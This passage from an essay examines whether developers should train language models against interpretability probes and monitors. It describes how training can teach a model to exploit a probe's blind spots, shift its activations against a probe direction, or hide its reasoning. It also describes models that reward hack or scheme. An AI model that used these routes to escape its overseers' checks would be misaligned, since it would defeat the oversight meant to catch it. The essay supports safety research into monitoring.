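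*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) defends research on the technique without endorsing its use in frontier models. Developers already train on imperfect stand-ins for what they want, such as a judge's opinion of an answer. Internals might reveal what answers can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda sees no reason in principle to permit training on behaviour but forbid training on internals, and thinks researchers should settle the question with experiments.

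Another defence is that frontier companies are unlikely to adopt the technique soon, because it would be a "massive pain" to add to their training systems. A commenter disagreed and estimated that using a probe's output as a reward would take "at most a few days to implement". Nanda agreed that this version would be easier than the others, but still expected companies to adopt it only for a large gain.

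Bronson Schoen, another commenter, argued that companies will use any technique that helps them unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment. Schoen called this an "inverted burden of proof" and saw it as a problem with leaving the matter to experiments. Nanda replied that such a demonstration would be easy to produce, though it would also have to show that the damaged tool had been useful. That reply assumes outsiders can test the technique under realistic conditions before a company depends on it, which is harder if the company keeps its training methods secret.

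### Whether training selects for concealment

The second premise is true in that training on a check makes passes more common, but people dispute how many of the new passes come from better behaviour. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (williawa, March 2026) argues that nearly all of them can come from better behaviour if the probe is accurate to begin with and is used only to supply a reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already does some of the time, and an accurate probe seldom passes an attempt by mistake.

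In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Suppose that 16 of 32 attempts at a coding task are hacks and that a probe has the same error rates as the detector above. On average, the probe lets through 15.2 honest attempts and 1.6 hacks, so about nine in ten of the attempts it lets through are honest.

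But an honest attempt may not earn the reward. Suppose it solves the task 30% of the time, while a hack always appears to, and that flagged attempts earn nothing. An honest attempt then earns $0.95\times0.3=0.285$ on average. What a hack earns depends on the kind of error the probe makes:

- If the probe misses a random tenth of all hacks, a hack earns 0.1 on average, and training favours honest attempts.
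- If there are ten equally common kinds of hack and the probe always misses one of them, that kind earns 1 every time, and training strengthens it faster than anything else.

The probe's detection rate is 90% whether its errors are random or systematic. As with heat-map labels, random errors do little harm, but the model learns the systematic ones. It doesn't have to disguise its activations to exploit them, since the probe missed those cases from the start.

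Nanda also argues that an intervention can work even if a model could get around it, as long as the desired behaviour is easier to learn. This is because gradient descent tends to take the easiest route. In the example, raising the honest success rate from 30% to nearly 100% would remove most of the advantage of the undetected hack. Nanda expects the damage to depend on what the training is for. Teaching a model to write less cluttered code seems unlikely to affect a lie detector, while training it not to cheat might make deception in general harder to detect.

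A developer can also add the probe's reading to the loss and let gradients pass through the probe. A linear probe measures the activation $h$ along a single direction $v$ and outputs $v^\top h$, so training can lower the reading directly by shifting $h$ slightly against $v$. williawa expects a model to make this small shift long before it rebuilds the many circuits behind reward hacking.

One commenter on Nanda's post drew the opposite conclusion about which method is more dangerous. The commenter argued that training with gradients through a probe would probably disable only that probe, whereas a model trained by reward might learn to avoid setting off probes in general ("I expect it to generalize to more probes"). The two views are compatible, because rewards may improve behaviour more than gradients do but also damage more probes where they fail.

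There is also a question about the right comparison. A commenter on williawa's post considers a company that doesn't train on interpretability and discards every model it catches. Let $p_c$ be the share of its models that are misaligned and catchable, and $p_u$ the share that are misaligned and uncatchable. If $q_u$ is the share of misaligned models that a second company gets by training on the tool, the second company does better only when

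$$q_u < \frac{p_u}{1-p_c}$$

In the detector example without false alarms, the right-hand side is 0.02/0.82, or 2.4%. williawa objected that one shouldn't count whole models as aligned or misaligned, because a single model has many tendencies and sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly. That description fits reward hacking reasonably well, but the commenter's version better fits the case that worries Mowshowitz, in which a model conceals a lasting goal. williawa also accepts that the argument from accurate probes would probably fail against a superintelligent model that was working out how to deceive the probe.

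### Keeping the reward away from beliefs

Byrnes thinks that training language models on interpretability in the straightforward way is almost certainly a bad idea, but that a different kind of learning system could avoid the problem. Byrnes gives human compassion as an example. People feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Something in the brain must therefore read a belief and turn it into a reward or punishment, yet people don't normally respond by learning to believe the friend is fine.

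Byrnes explains this by saying that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. As a simplification, let a vector $b$ represent a thought or plan, and let the weights $w$ represent desires. The plan's appeal is

$$V(b) = w^\top b$$

Rewards change $w$, while prediction errors change the system that produces $b$. A reward triggered by a belief can make a plan more or less appealing, but it can't directly change the belief. A language model isn't divided this way, because the same training signal can change all of its weights.

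A few days later Byrnes added a correction. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans, one that sets off an alarm and one that doesn't. If the system happens to try the second plan, the reward makes it more likely to do so again. Hacks that the probe always misses pose the same problem. Byrnes still considers the design "much less obviously doomed" than the equivalent for language models, because the reward can't directly create new ways around the alarm.

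People also seem to learn to evade such internal readings. Byrnes suggests that some autistic adults avoid eye contact because their innate reaction to it is overwhelming, and learn other habits that prevent such reactions. They may still understand that someone is angry with them. On this account, they hold an accurate belief without the usual reaction to it, much as a probe could stop detecting lies while the model still represented its statements as false.

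Nobody has shown how to separate beliefs from desires in a language model. One commenter suggested using gradient routing, which restricts some updates to chosen parts of a network, so that training on rewards would update only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter added that such parameters may not exist.

Prasad and colleagues' frozen copy provides part of the separation, but training can still change the policy's own activations, which a developer would want to inspect later.

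### Two tools that read the same activations

Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. The training tools run constantly, so they need to use little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. Testing happens less often, so it can use tools that take more compute, such as activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations) and agents that investigate a model at length. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool that describes activations in plain language and could also be used for testing.

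How much a second detector helps depends on whether training against the first also weakens the second. Suppose training on the first detector repaired half of the bad models it flagged, leaving 110 bad models among 1,000. Like the first, the second detector normally flags 90% of bad models and 5% of good ones.

| Second detector's catch rate on the remaining bad models | Bad models that pass both | Share of passing models that are bad |
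|---|---|---|
| 90% (training had no effect on it) | 11 | 1.3% |
| 30% (training also weakened it) | 77 | 8.3% |
| 5% (no better than its false-alarm rate) | 104.5 | 11% |

Testing the second detector on ordinary models wouldn't show which row applies, because its catch rate drops only for models trained against the first detector.

Tools that read the same activations can fail together. If training moves information into a form that a linear probe can't read, a more flexible tool may still recover it. But if the information moves to a layer that neither tool reads, or if the model misbehaves without representing its behaviour as deceptive, both tools will fail. Tools can also share errors unrelated to activations. For example, if the same judge labelled the examples of lying for both tools, they will tend to miss the lies that the judge missed.

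Goodfire acknowledges part of this in a footnote, noting that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how different the tools can be. The company is more hopeful about activation oracles because they can express more complicated relationships. But an activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations, and its answers may be plausible but wrong.

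Schoen argues that developers should keep a detector out of training, because a model's internals produce its written reasoning, which in turn leads to its behaviour. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the reasoning, and if they train on the reasoning as well, they can still check the internals. If they also train on the internals and the bad signs disappear, they have nothing earlier to inspect and may just have "obfuscated internals". Nanda replied that internals can be checked in more than one way. A non-linear probe might work where a linear one fails, and a probe for one concept might still work after training on a probe for another. These are real possibilities, but before training on some tools, a developer would need to know which others will keep working.

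It also matters whether the developer freezes the probe. If the probe stays frozen during training, Nanda expects that the developer can probably train a new one on the finished model. If the developer instead retrains the probe every 100 steps, training keeps pushing the model's representations away from each new version, and they may end up in a form that no such probe can read. A commenter questioned this and proposed recomputing the probe continuously, with gradients passing through its construction, so that shifting the representations wouldn't evade it. Nanda answered that repeated refreshing "will eventually break your ability to probe", because it puts pressure on whether the model can be probed at all. Nanda also thinks that retraining would make the technique more effective, so developers would have to weigh that benefit against the risk of losing the ability to probe.

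Behavioural tests don't rely on shared activations. They work well when testers know what to change, as when researchers removed the copyright tag from photographs of horses. With a misaligned model, testers may not know which circumstances would trigger the bad behaviour, and they can't easily create a situation in which the model believes nobody is watching. Developers also train heavily on behaviour, so the objection to training on a check applies here too. Behavioural tests are most informative in situations quite unlike those used in training.

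Keeping a check out of training doesn't fully protect it either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone can make a model's written reasoning look safer than its behaviour. It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether a check has been damaged. OpenAI investigated a case where a grader accidentally saw a model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the evidence ruled out a huge, easily measured effect, but not one that was too weak for OpenAI's methods to detect and still strong enough to seriously damage the reasoning as a check.

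### Responding to an alarm without penalising it

When a monitor flags misbehaviour, a developer has several options besides ignoring it or training the model to avoid being flagged. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours what it calls targeted interventions. If a model cheats on a coding exercise, the developer can repair the exercise so that cheating no longer works. The developer can also have a language model describe what went wrong, turn the description into a general principle, and train the model to reason about that principle. The author thinks this is less likely to produce hidden misbehaviour than a simple penalty, but hasn't tested it.

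A commenter on williawa's post described a cautious version. The developer watches a measure of reward hacking during training and stops the run when the measure rises. People then examine the exercises on which the model has suddenly improved, fix any that allowed cheating, and restart training from a point before the cheating began. The model never receives a reward for a low reading. The commenter admits that the model could still learn a hack that the measure misses, but it would get no extra reward for escaping detection.

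Discarding flagged attempts offers less protection than repairing the exercises, though it sounds similarly mild. In the coding example, the model would still learn from the 1.6 undetected hacks, and if these were all of one kind, that kind would spread much as it would under a penalty. Repairing the exercises removes the benefit of both detected and undetected hacks, as long as they exploit the same fault.

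*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* concludes that developers should probably train on some stand-ins for good behaviour, perhaps many, and save others for evaluation. It treats deliberate scheming differently from carelessness or cheating, and concludes that a developer who catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it. This is sensible given the detector example, because a developer who trained a scheming model until it passed could not tell whether it had stopped scheming or learned to hide it, and that difference matters most when the problem is scheming.

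Some people would eventually train on the reserved tools too. A commenter on williawa's post, who credits the idea to Herbie Bradley, argued that a held-out check works only for a limited time. A model may eventually learn all the general tricks that would defeat the check, even if it is never trained on it, and the developer then loses little by using the check for training. It is hard to know when this has happened, because a check flags nothing both when it has stopped working and when the model has no problem to detect.

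### How much Anthropic relies on these tools

The objection matters less if the tools are not useful as checks. In February 2026 Nanda considered it unsettled whether they were. No lie detector seemed trustworthy, and Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Nanda regarded the uses they described as experimental and "non-load-bearing".

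By December, Anthropic increasingly needed interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour during training and deployment, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The update adds that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. The interpretability team has also invested heavily in investigating why models misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real people and systems. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

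The issue is urgent partly because developers may become less able to rely on another check, reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning internally, developers will depend more on tools that read activations, so it would matter more if training made those tools unreliable.
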